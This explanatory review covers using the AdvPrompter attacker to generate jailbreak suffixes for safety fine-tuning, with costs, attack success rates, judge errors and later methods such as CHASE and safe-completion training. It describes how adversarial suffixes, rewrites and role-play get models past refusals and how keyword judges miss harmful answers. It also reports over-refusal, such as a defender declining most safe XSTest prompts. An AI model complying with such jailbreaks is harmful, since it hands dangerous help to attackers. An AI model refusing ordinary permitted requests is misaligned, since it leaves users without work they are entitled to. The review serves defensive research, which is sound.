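# Fine-tuning language models for safety on adversarial prompts from AdvPrompter

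## What AdvPrompter is and why its speed matters for safety training

AdvPrompter is a language model that writes short additions to harmful requests, meant to get another language model to answer what it would normally refuse. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, presented it mainly as a tool for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points. They also proposed using it for defense. Because AdvPrompter generates attacks quickly, a developer can produce thousands of them and train the attacked model to refuse. After this training, the same attacker almost always failed against the two models they tested.

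### Safety training and its gaps

A language model learns from very large collections of text, which contain toxic and dangerous material that nobody can fully filter out. Developers therefore give the model safety training. They fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, guided by human preferences about good and bad responses. A chat model trained this way will normally decline to explain how to commit a crime.

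A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Many jailbreaks, including AdvPrompter's, use an adversarial suffix, which is text the attacker adds after the unchanged harmful request to make the target model (the one under attack) comply. Other rewordings that keep the request's meaning would also work in principle, but Paulus and colleagues used only suffixes for simplicity, as earlier researchers had done.

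Adversarial fine-tuning uses such attacks as training data. The developer collects attack prompts, pairs each with a safe response, usually a short refusal, and trains the target model further on the pairs. The model already refuses the plain request but isn't in the habit of refusing it in unfamiliar wording, so the pairs give it examples of doing so. A handful of examples is unlikely to be enough because the model could memorise them, so the method needs many attack prompts, preferably with some variety.

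Adversarial prompts were hard to produce in large numbers. People can write jailbreaks by hand, but the work is slow and misses some vulnerabilities. Automatic methods have to search for a suffix that works. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible suffixes of twenty tokens. The two methods that Paulus and colleagues used for comparison both start a new search for each prompt. GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, typically finds a suffix that works but reads as nonsense. AutoDAN, which Zhu and colleagues published the same year, builds a readable suffix token by token. Both take around twenty minutes per prompt.

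### Predicting the answer instead of searching for it

AdvPrompter starts as an ordinary pretrained language model. Its training alternates between two steps. First, a search finds a promising suffix for each harmful request in a training set. Then the developer fine-tunes AdvPrompter on those suffixes, which makes it more likely to generate similar ones. The search takes its candidates from AdvPrompter's predictions, so each round of training gives the next search better candidates. Early in training, the suffixes it found were worse than AutoDAN's, but later they matched or surpassed them.

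For a request *x*, an adversarial search tries to find the suffix *q* that minimizes a loss *L*(*x*, *q*) with two parts. One part is small when the target model is likely to begin a compliant answer. The other is small when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a high probability, which is a rough measure of natural wording. GCG and AutoDAN solve a problem of this general kind separately for each request and reuse nothing from earlier solutions. AdvPrompter learns a function that maps *x* directly to a good *q*. After training, it needs no search, even for requests that were not in the training set. It continues the text as any language model would and produces a suffix in one to two seconds. Generation is partly random, so the same request can yield many different suffixes.

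This is called amortised optimisation. To amortise a cost is to spread it over time, and here what is spread is the computation needed to solve many similar problems during training. In slides on Paulus and colleagues' *AdvPrompter*, Brandon Amos, one of the senior authors, compares search to slow thinking, which solves each problem from scratch, and amortisation to fast thinking, which predicts the solution. The prediction is approximate, and amortisation saves computation only on new problems that resemble the ones in training. This second limit matters to a defender because the loss depends on the target model, so AdvPrompter learns what works against one particular version of it. Fine-tuning produces a different version, and AdvPrompter's predictions may be worse against it until someone retrains AdvPrompter.

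Readable suffixes are also more useful as training data than nonsensical ones like GCG's, which a simple perplexity filter can catch before they reach the target model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In tests against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, GCG's suffixes had a perplexity above 90,000, AutoDAN's about 80, and AdvPrompter's 12. A perplexity of 12 gives a filter little basis for flagging a suffix, so the target model itself has to learn to refuse.

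### What 2,000 attack prompts cost

Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned each target on 2,000 generated prompts. Training AdvPrompter against a seven-billion-parameter target took 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100 GPUs. Generating 2,000 prompts at one to two seconds each then takes 33 to 67 minutes. By comparison, the per-prompt searches averaged 20.6 and 22.9 minutes for a single prompt.

| Way of producing the prompts | Cost before the first prompt | Cost of each prompt | Total for 2,000 |
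|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 16 h 12 min | 1–2 seconds | about 17 hours |
| A separate search for each prompt | none | 20.6–22.9 minutes | 29–32 days |
| One universal suffix for all requests | 5.6–6.0 hours | practically none | about 6 hours |

Training AdvPrompter takes as long as 42 to 47 searches, so it saves time overall after about 45 prompts. For a target with 13 billion parameters, training took just over 20 hours, and the break-even point is about 55 prompts.

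These totals are calculated from the average times in the paper, not measured. The search times are averages over all the target models, some of them larger than seven billion parameters, so they probably somewhat overstate the time for a small target. If each search needs only one GPU, the break-even point in GPU time doubles to about 90 prompts. A developer with thirty GPUs could run the searches in parallel and finish in a day or so, though the computing time would cost the same. Even so, AdvPrompter would use far less GPU time than the searches at 2,000 prompts.

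A more serious objection is that the comparison is based on the number of prompts, regardless of whether they work. The usual measure of success is the attack success rate at *k* attempts (ASR@*k*), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Paulus and colleagues measured it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, some of which they held out of training. On the held-out requests, a single AdvPrompter suffix succeeded against Vicuna-7B 33.4% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 87.5% of requests. The per-prompt searches did much better with a single attempt, at 93% and 99%, but they were tested on requests from the training portion. A developer who wanted 2,000 successful attacks on Vicuna-7B would therefore need roughly 6,000 attempts with AdvPrompter. That adds an hour or two of generation, plus the time to run the target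 model and check its answers, but the total is still far below a month.

AdvPrompter remains faster than per-prompt searches against a model with stronger safety training, but fewer of its attacks work. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, which its developers had red-teamed heavily, one AdvPrompter suffix per request succeeded on 1% of unseen requests. At that rate, 2,000 successful attacks would take about 200,000 attempts, or between two and five days of generation alone. A variant that began with suffixes found against another model reached 12.5%, which cuts generation time to between four and nine hours. The per-prompt searches succeeded on fewer than a quarter of requests.

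The last row of the table, a universal suffix, takes less time than AdvPrompter. Both GCG and AutoDAN can search for such a suffix, which is a single text that works on as many requests as possible. The search takes about six hours, and the developer can then attach the result to any number of requests. But every prompt then ends in the same words, so a model fine-tuned on them could learn to refuse whenever that string appears and learn nothing about other attacks. The number of distinct prompts is also limited. AdvBench's 520 instructions with one suffix make 520 prompts, and reaching 2,000 takes about four different suffixes for each instruction, which AdvPrompter can supply by generating again.

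### Another answer to the cost problem

Search takes even more compute in adversarial training in the strict sense, where the developer recomputes the attacks during training as the model changes. Mazeika and colleagues had done this with GCG in their R2D2 method. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues put the time for one R2D2 weight update at 26 minutes on a single A100.

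Xhonneux and colleagues instead attacked the model's embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. Because these numbers, unlike words, can be changed by any small amount, ordinary gradient methods can quickly find a small shift that pushes the model towards a harmful answer. The shifted numbers do not correspond to any readable prompt, but this does not matter if the aim is only to train against them. Computing one such attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. An update took 3.2 seconds, on batches a quarter of the size, and Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that the whole training took 299 times less computation. The resulting models also became much more resistant to attacks made of actual text, which was not obvious beforehand.

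Xhonneux and colleagues treated fine-tuning on a generated set of attacks as a separate line of work because the set does not adapt to the model during training. This is a fair description of a single round with AdvPrompter, since the attacks are generated before fine-tuning starts. The attacks are real text that a person can read and check, and the developer can store and reuse them.

Training on embedding attacks alone is now an older approach. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) combined them with text attacks in May 2025. In a March 2026 talk at Stanford, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, AdvPrompter co-author Zharmagambetov described generating attacks and then fine-tuning on them as the current approach, and presented AdvGame, in which attacker and defender train together, as an alternative.

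### Authors and versions

Arman Zharmagambetov and Anselm Paulus were joint first authors of *AdvPrompter*, with co-authors Chuan Guo, Brandon Amos and Yuandong Tian. Zharmagambetov was then a postdoctoral researcher at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, and is now a research scientist there. Paulus, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, did the work at Meta. The first version is dated 29 April 2024, and they published a revised version at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in July 2025 (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025).

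In the April 2024 abstract, the authors wrote that fine-tuning on AdvPrompter's data can make models more robust "while maintaining performance, i.e. high MMLU scores" (MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge). In the 2025 abstract, they described training on the suffixes as "a promising strategy" for improving robustness and left out the clause about performance.

Paulus and colleagues also toned down their claims for the attack in the same revision, from "state-of-the-art" results to "highly competitive" ones, and they still described the retrained model as "noticeably harder to fool" in a lay summary for the conference, so this change should not be read as a retraction. But readers who know only the 2024 abstract may expect more of the method than the team later promised, especially about how well the fine-tuned model keeps its earlier abilities. Amos is even more modest in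 the slides, where he notes beside the fine-tuning result that much better defences may exist and that "this is just an easy one to explore".

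## Building the data set, fine-tuning the model and testing its resistance

Paulus and colleagues tested the defence on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they used the AdvPrompter that had attacked it most successfully to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts, then trained the model to refuse them. When they attacked the fine-tuned models with the same AdvPrompters, the attacks almost never worked. After they trained the AdvPrompters further against the fine-tuned models, the attacks succeeded about a third as often as they had on the original models.

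### The recipe

Each training example consists of a harmful request *x*, a suffix *q* from AdvPrompter and a refusal *r*. The refusal names the thing it declines to do, as in "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide a tutorial on building a bomb." Paulus and colleagues describe the training as supervised fine-tuning, which normally means minimising the negative log-probability of the refusal:

loss = −log *p*(*r* | *x*, *q*) = −[log *p*(*r*₁ | *x*, *q*) + log *p*(*r*₂ | *x*, *q*, *r*₁) + …]

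Here *r*₁, *r*₂, … are the tokens of the refusal, and *p* is the probability that the target model assigns to each one, given the prompt and the earlier refusal tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model is certain to produce it, and adds more as its probability falls. For example, if a suffix has cut the chance of a reply opening with "I'm" to 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the chance to 90%, it adds only 0.1.

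The attacker's loss has the same form, with a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" in place of the refusal. It also gives the first tokens more weight, because they strongly influence the rest of the answer. The attack and the defence therefore conflict most directly at the first word of the reply. The probabilities of all possible first words add up to one, so raising the probability of "I'm" lowers the total probability of the other openings. The model probably learns less from the later tokens, since a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot" is already likely to continue as a refusal.

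Paulus and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to them the product of two small matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. For AdvPrompter itself, they used a rank of 8. At that rank, adjusting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which contains almost 17 million numbers, requires training only 65,536. They do not report the rank for the target models. The fine-tuning of those models was light by the standards of safety training, with one pass (epoch) through the 2,000 prompts and a learning rate of 5e-5 (0.00005), a tenth of the rate used for AdvPrompter.

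### What the recipe leaves open

The paper omits several details needed to repeat the experiment, including which instructions the 2,000 prompts were built on. Paulus and colleagues divided AdvBench's 520 instructions into a training set of 312, a validation set of 104 and a test set of 104. They most likely used the training set, which would mean six or seven suffixes per instruction. If the prompts included validation instructions, the tests below would show only that the model refuses instructions it was trained to refuse.

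Even a clean split would leave some overlap, because AdvBench is repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. A random split would put about 14 in the training set and five in the validation set. For this reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used only 50 AdvBench requests, a subset from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

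It is also unclear whether the 2,000 prompts included failed attacks. On the training requests, a single suffix from the chosen AdvPrompter succeeded 62.5% of the time against Vicuna and 67.6% against Mistral. Without filtering, Vicuna's 2,000 prompts would have included about 750 that it already refused. Training on these would do little harm, but it would also teach the model little, because the loss on them is already low. Paulus and colleagues write of retraining the chatbot "on the failures exposed by AdvPrompter", which suggests that they kept only successful attacks, but this is a single phrase in their summary for the general public.

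Filtering can keep prompts that are no longer harmful, because some suffixes change the meaning of the request. Paulus and colleagues show a case in which a request about getting away with cyberbullying turned into one about recognising it. The model replied with advice on prevention, but their automatic judge counted this as a successful attack. If such a prompt enters the training data with a refusal attached, the model learns to refuse a reasonable question.

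The last gap, probably the most important for a developer, is that the paper does not mention mixing harmless requests with helpful answers into the training data. If every training example ends in a refusal, the model can reduce its loss by refusing everything, and the formula does not penalise that. The attack success rate can't reveal the problem, because a model that refused every prompt would score a perfect 0%.

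### The fixed-attacker test

A fixed-attacker test runs the attacker that supplied the training data against the fine-tuned model, without retraining the attacker. Paulus and colleagues reported the attack success rate in this test for one attempt per request (ASR@1) and for six (ASR@6).

| Target model | Requests | ASR@1 before | ASR@1 after | ASR@6 before | ASR@6 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
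| Vicuna-7B | training | 62.5% | 1.3% | 90.7% | 3.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | validation | 43.3% | 0.9% | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B | training | 67.6% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | validation | 58.7% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 1.9% |

Vicuna's starting rate of 43.3% is higher than the 33.4% given earlier for held-out requests. The 33.4% is an average over three training runs, measured on the test set, while the 43.3% comes from the best AdvPrompter, measured on the validation set. If Paulus and colleagues picked the best one by its validation results, the "before" column is slightly too high, but the error is negligible compared with the drop after fine-tuning.

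After fine-tuning, the success rates on training and validation requests are almost the same. This is good evidence that the model did not just memorise the requests, but only if the 2,000 prompts came from the training set alone. If they came from both sets, one would expect similar rates anyway, so the result is not evidence of generalisation.

The percentages represent very few successful attacks. With 104 validation requests, 0.9% is one request, 1.9% is two and 3.8% is four. Mistral's 0.0% means that none of the 104 attacks worked, but this could happen by luck even if the model were still vulnerable. If the true success rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^104, which is 5% when *p* is 2.8%. Zero successes are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. For Vicuna, with one success, the corresponding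 limit is 4.5%. Both limits are somewhat too optimistic because AdvBench contains near-duplicate requests, which are not independent tests.

The fall from 61 successful attacks to none is far too large to be chance, but the sample size matters for estimating how rare the remaining failures are. To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester would need about 300 different requests with no successful attacks.

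An attacker can also keep trying. Mistral refused all 104 requests when AdvPrompter had one attempt at each, but complied with two when AdvPrompter had six. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, but repeating them still raises the chance of success.

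One refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request every time. In their attack experiments, Paulus and colleagues used greedy generation, where the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same reply to the same prompt. They mention no other setting for the fine-tuned models. Chatbots in use often sample their words with some randomness, so an unlikely harmful reply can eventually appear. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat each of their 50 requests 100 times, in the original wording and with a common sampling setting. The model had refused all of these plain requests in the main benchmark, but a language-model judge now found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and picking the worst of 100 also magnifies the judge's mistakes, so the true share may be lower.

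### Training the attacker again

In the fixed-attacker test, AdvPrompter was still trained against the original model. An adaptive attack, optimised against the defended model itself, gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do.

Paulus and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model's resistance by continuing to train AdvPrompter with that model as the new target, alternating between search and fine-tuning as before. At each stage they measured ASR@1 on the validation requests, and they did the same for an attack on the original model. They describe the attack on the fine-tuned model as "roughly 3x less effective".

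The paper plots the rates but does not list them, so the percentages for the retrained attacker here are rough conversions. A threefold reduction from the starting rates in the table would leave about 14% for Vicuna and 20% for Mistral, well above the 0.9% and 0.0% of the fixed-attacker test. On Vicuna, the fixed attacker became about 48 times less successful, while the retrained one became three times less successful. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the old attacker being out of date. The retrained attacker would do better still with six attempts per request, though the paper gives no figure for this.

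According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness* (2024), recent work suggests that adversarial fine-tuning "largely serves to suppress rather than remove" unwanted capabilities. The fine-tuning described here gives no reason to expect removal. It makes refusal more likely on 2,000 particular prompts, but the knowledge needed for a harmful answer can remain in the model, where a suffix that bypasses the refusal could still elicit it. The retrained attacker's success is what we would expect if the capabilities were only suppressed, though it doesn't prove that they were.

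Whether a developer should plan for 1% or for 15 to 20% depends partly on what access attackers have to the model. Training AdvPrompter requires the probabilities the target assigns to its output, but not its gradients. Anyone who has downloaded an open model such as Vicuna can obtain these probabilities. The original training took about 16 hours on two GPUs, and there is no reason to think that retraining takes more computation. Someone who sees only the text of a closed model's replies cannot train against it directly and has to develop the attack on another model. In that case, the fixed-attacker figure may be more accurate, but only for attacks that resemble AdvPrompter's.

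The threefold figure may overstate how well the defence works. The retrained AdvPrompter started from the version whose suffixes the model had just learned to refuse, and a fresh start might have led to different suffixes. Paulus and colleagues also didn't run the per-prompt searches, GCG and AutoDAN, against the fine-tuned models. These searches had succeeded against the original Vicuna on nearly all of the training requests, so they would have been a demanding test.

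### A judge that looks for apologies

All these rates depend on an automatic judge of whether an attack worked. By default, Paulus and colleagues used keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". They name no other judge for the fine-tuned models.

If a reply opens with an apology, the judge records a refusal, whatever comes next. This makes the test circular for a model trained to produce such phrases. Paulus and colleagues themselves report a case in which a target model was asked for an app that collects personal data without consent. The model apologised that it could not develop apps and then explained how to build one, but the judge recorded a failed attack.

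The cyberbullying case is the opposite error, a harmless answer counted as a successful attack. Such errors inflate the success rates before fine-tuning, when few replies contain an apology. After fine-tuning, nearly all replies contain one, so harmful answers may be missed more often. Both errors make the improvement look larger than it is.

Because of these errors, Paulus and colleagues added a second judge, StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues had designed to measure how useful a reply would be to someone with harmful intentions. It gives a language model the request and the reply, and asks whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, the last two on a scale from 1 to 5. After rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

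score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content.

To check the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the jailbreak methods also had a modest negative correlation with the human raters' ranking (−0.39), so it tended to place higher the methods that people placed lower. StrongREJECT was off by 0.01 on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. Keyword matching's average error may not carry over to a fine-tuned model, because none of the four models had just been trained to open with the phrases on the keyword list.

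Paulus and colleagues reported StrongREJECT scores only for the original Vicuna and Mistral, not for the fine-tuned versions. Under StrongREJECT, AdvPrompter's single-attempt result fell from 33.4% to 22.7% on Vicuna and from 54.3% to 35.1% on Mistral. They write that the order of the attack methods stayed the same. This is true for ten attempts, but with one attempt on Mistral, AdvPrompter dropped from first to second, behind GCG's universal suffix.

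The same comparison gives some indication of how often keyword matching misses harmful answers. For GCG's universal suffix on Vicuna, the single-attempt result rose from 36.7% to 46.0% under the stricter judge, StrongREJECT. A reply can score at most 1, so at least 46% of the replies received some credit, while only 36.7% were free of refusal phrases. At least 9% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but still gave an answer that StrongREJECT did not treat as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar on Vicuna when they rewrote requests as persuasive appeals. Keyword matching counted 92% as successes, and a judge following StrongREJECT's criteria counted all of them.

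Even so, most of the replies after fine-tuning are probably real refusals, because the training examples stop after the refusal and the model has likely learned to stop there too. A keyword count cannot confirm this, but checking would be easy. Two models giving six replies to each of 104 requests produce 1,248 replies, and Souly and colleagues used a small commercial model to judge about three times as many for less than a dollar. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on such data should score the replies this way and read at least some of them in full.

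### Two models and one kind of attack

Vicuna and Mistral were among the easier models to attack. The fine-tuning experiment did not include Llama-2-7B-chat, which had much stronger safety training. Paulus and colleagues therefore tested whether AdvPrompter's data can make a weakly protected model harder to attack, but not whether it can do the same for a well-protected one.

Vicuna's protection was weak enough that some harmful requests worked without a suffix. When Nguyen and colleagues sent it their 50 AdvBench requests unchanged, the stricter judge rated 24% of the replies harmful, and keyword matching found no refusal phrases in 30%. They used a different selection of requests and sampled the replies, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from the 43.3% in the table. But the figures suggest that part of the gain came from ordinary safety training that Vicuna had lacked.

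A developer could test whether AdvPrompter's suffixes add to the model's resistance by fine-tuning a second copy on the plain requests with the same refusals. The developer could also fine-tune a third copy using suffixes from an ordinary Llama-2 model that was not trained as an attacker. Those suffixes also got past Vicuna's refusals more often as the number of attempts grew. If either copy resisted AdvPrompter as well as the first, the 16 hours of training AdvPrompter would have contributed little. The paper reports neither comparison.

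The tests were also limited to suffixes on AdvBench requests. The persuasive appeals that worked on all 50 requests change the wording of the request itself, as do translations and fictional framings. Training on suffixes might also protect against some of these, but Paulus and colleagues did not test this. For the 2025 version they added HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The abstract mentions HarmBench only for the attack results and names no data set for the defence.

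## Checking what the model lost in general ability and helpfulness

Paulus and colleagues tested the general ability of the fine-tuned models with two benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. Scores on MT-bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell by about 2% for one model and 8% for the other. Neither benchmark is designed to detect over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), the side effect one would most expect from training on refusals.

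### Knowledge and conversation

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering 57 subjects. The model only has to pick the right letter, and here it saw five worked examples before each question. After fine-tuning, Vicuna's score fell from 47.1 to 46.9 and Mistral's from 59.4 to 59.1. On the full test, that means about 28 fewer correct answers for Vicuna and 42 fewer for Mistral, so the models kept nearly all the knowledge that MMLU measures.

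MT-bench has 80 two-turn conversations, in which the second request follows up on the first. Another language model scores the replies from 1 to 10. A reply can lose points for being wrong, being unhelpful, ignoring part of the request or refusing it, so a model can score lower even if it has kept its knowledge.

Paulus and colleagues added MT-bench in the 2025 revision. One model's score fell from 7.52 to 7.38 (a 1.9% loss), and the other's fell from 6.05 to 5.59 (7.6%). Since the lowest possible score is 1, the losses are slightly larger as a share of the points a model can lose (2.1% and 9.1%).

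A drop in these averages can have different causes. A model would lose about 0.46 points if it refused one request in eleven, received a score of 1 for each refusal, and answered the rest as well as before. It could lose the same amount if all its replies became slightly worse. Someone would have to read the replies to tell which had happened.

The 2024 claim that the model maintained its performance was based on MMLU, and it still looks right for general knowledge. For conversation, the smaller drop could easily be noise, since the test has only 80 conversations. The larger drop is harder to dismiss as noise, and it is noticeable for a single pass through 2,000 prompts.

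### How a model can refuse in chat and still pass

A model that has learned to refuse most chat requests can still score high on MMLU. Chat models are trained with a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that the standard way of running MMLU leaves this template out. Without it, the model is not in chat mode, so the refusals it learned may not lower its score.

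Xhonneux and colleagues saw a problem of this kind in a model trained with R2D2, the method that recomputes attacks during training. The model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" The same change of wording also got it to explain how to build a bomb. They traced this to the training data. Collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands, and the model had learned to refuse that style of sentence. They also note that such a model can even look useful on MT-bench, which does use the chat template.

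AdvPrompter's data could also teach a model to refuse commands in general, because every prompt begins with an unchanged AdvBench instruction and only the suffixes vary. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for this problem by writing 40 harmless requests in the grammatical style of HarmBench and counting the refusals by hand, which a developer could do in an afternoon.

### Why training on refusals invites over-refusal

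Training only on refusals does not penalise a model that refuses everything. Mazeika and colleagues ran into this when they developed R2D2. They had to add a term to the loss that rewards good answers to ordinary requests:

loss = (loss on attack prompts) − log *p*(helpful answer | harmless request)

Even with the second term, the model refused to tell a story, so adding arbitrary harmless data is not enough. The harmless examples probably need to resemble the harmful ones in form, so that the model has to attend to the purpose of the request.

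The proportion of harmless examples matters too, but adding more does not necessarily make the model more helpful. *ChatBug* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna against attacks that exploit the chat template, with harmless examples making up either 20% or 80% of the data and with 5 or 20 passes through it. MT-bench scores varied by about a point between settings. Training with 20% harmless examples and 5 passes gave the best score and the lowest attack success rate, though none of the mixtures improved protection against these attacks.

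Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a method that needs no harmless examples. Their loss penalizes large departures from the original model, which prevents the trained model from refusing requests of every kind. On standard benchmarks, this model lost no more ability than the one trained with harmless examples.

A developer can test for over-refusal directly by sending the model harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. XSTest contains 250 of these, in ten types of 25, and 200 unsafe requests. Without the unsafe requests, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 prompts with responses, also includes harmless requests written in the form of harmful ones. The developer should run the same test with the same judge before and after fine-tuning, because chat models already refuse some of these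 requests.

The 2024 AdvPrompter paper reports no test of whether the fine-tuned models still comply with harmless requests, and MT-bench, which the revision added, does not measure this. Good MMLU results offer little reassurance, because compliance can fall while MMLU holds steady. In AdvGame, the later method presented by Zharmagambetov, a Qwen model's MMLU score stayed at 71.8 while its compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests fell from 100% to 94.4%.

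### CHASE: broader protection at a high price

The loss can be much larger. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) at the University of New South Wales trained an attacker, then used its successful prompts to train a defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Unlike AdvPrompter, the CHASE attacker rewrites the whole request. It starts with no jailbreak examples, only an instruction to write one prompt that keeps the original intent.

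The attacker learns by trial and error. For each request it writes eight versions, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is

reward = bypass × intent

where "bypass" is the StrongREJECT score of the defender's reply, and "intent" is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the reply fulfils the original request. Because the two are multiplied, a rewrite earns nothing if it gets a detailed answer to a different, harmless question. An attacker rewarded for getting past refusals alone could take exactly that shortcut. On 100 examples, the intent judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of three human raters, all of them co-authors.

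The researchers trained the defender in two stages. They first rewarded it for refusing about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites, with a bonus for refusals that included an explanation and offered something constructive. This raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. They then fine-tuned it on its own best refusals and on harmless questions from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They describe the ratio of harmful to harmless examples as one to one, but also list three equal parts, two of which are refusals, which would mean refusals outnumbered helpful answers two to one.

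They then tested the defender against five kinds of attack not seen in training. On average, the StrongREJECT score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. The largest reduction, 75%, was against a method that evolves prompts by mutation (also called AutoDAN, but not the AutoDAN in the AdvPrompter paper). Protection was weakest against PAIR, which revises its prompt based on the model's refusals, with reductions of 20% and 28% on the two sets of requests. On one of the two tests with translated requests, the score worsened from 0.040 to 0.115.

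It is unclear whether the training and test requests overlapped. Half of the test requests came from JailbreakBench and half from BeaverTails. One appendix lists JailbreakBench as a source of training data, but another lists only BeaverTails. The BeaverTails test requests came from a separate split, and the average reduction on those alone works out to 42%, so any overlap did not produce the main result.

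As a control, the authors repeated the defender's training with PAIR prompts instead of the CHASE rewrites. The results support their explanation that the variety of attacks mattered. The new defender resisted PAIR far better, with reductions of 72% and 87%, but its average reduction across all five attacks was only 28.6%. Training on AdvPrompter's suffixes alone could have the same limitation.

The abstract reports "0% false-refusal on benign prompts". That result comes from 100 Alpaca questions, the same kind of question the defender had learned to answer in training. On XSTest, the defender answered 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts and left 139 unanswered.

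| Type of safe XSTest prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Real group, nonsensical discrimination | 44% |
| Invented group, real discrimination | 40% |
| Harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Harmless contexts, such as games and stories | 8% |

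Markasserithodi and colleagues give no XSTest result for the model before training. Zharmagambetov's AdvGame paper reports 84.4% for ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, though with a different judge. If the two papers' results are roughly comparable, the defence lowered the score by about 40 percentage points. The MT-bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, or 26%, mostly because of losses in mathematics, science and the humanities. Performance on coding and extracting information from text held up well.

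The authors defend some of these refusals. They cite earlier work which found that 98% of jailbreak prompts in circulation involve some form of pretending, and argue that caution about fiction guards against the main route of attack. They also quote Röttger and colleagues, who created XSTest, as suggesting that refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings may be worthwhile if it stops simple jailbreaks.

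This defence covers only part of the problem. Röttger and colleagues were writing about requests for unsafe content, whereas these 250 prompts are safe. The two types that clearly involve fiction or games account for only 44 of the 139 failures. Most of the others, such as questions that use a violent word figuratively, have nothing to do with pretending. Hand-written role-play jailbreaks, against which the protection should have been strongest, also still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The authors acknowledge that the defender reacts more to the framing of a request than to its intent.

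Two more rounds of training increased the average reduction in StrongREJECT scores to 76%. The paper gives no XSTest or MT-bench results for those rounds, so their effect on the model's general ability and helpfulness is unknown.

### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training depends too much on how a request sounds. In their example, OpenAI's o3, which was trained with refusals, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the technical values and pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals.

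Safe-completion training first shows the model examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then it rewards each reply according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both rated from 0 to 1. Suppose a dangerous but complete answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and a safe general answer gets 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. A flat refusal of a harmless question also earns very little, which gives the model a reason not to over-refuse. CHASE rewarded constructive refusals too, but its first stage contained only harmful prompts and gave no reward for answering any of them.

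Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

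That last gain comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, are a better check. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

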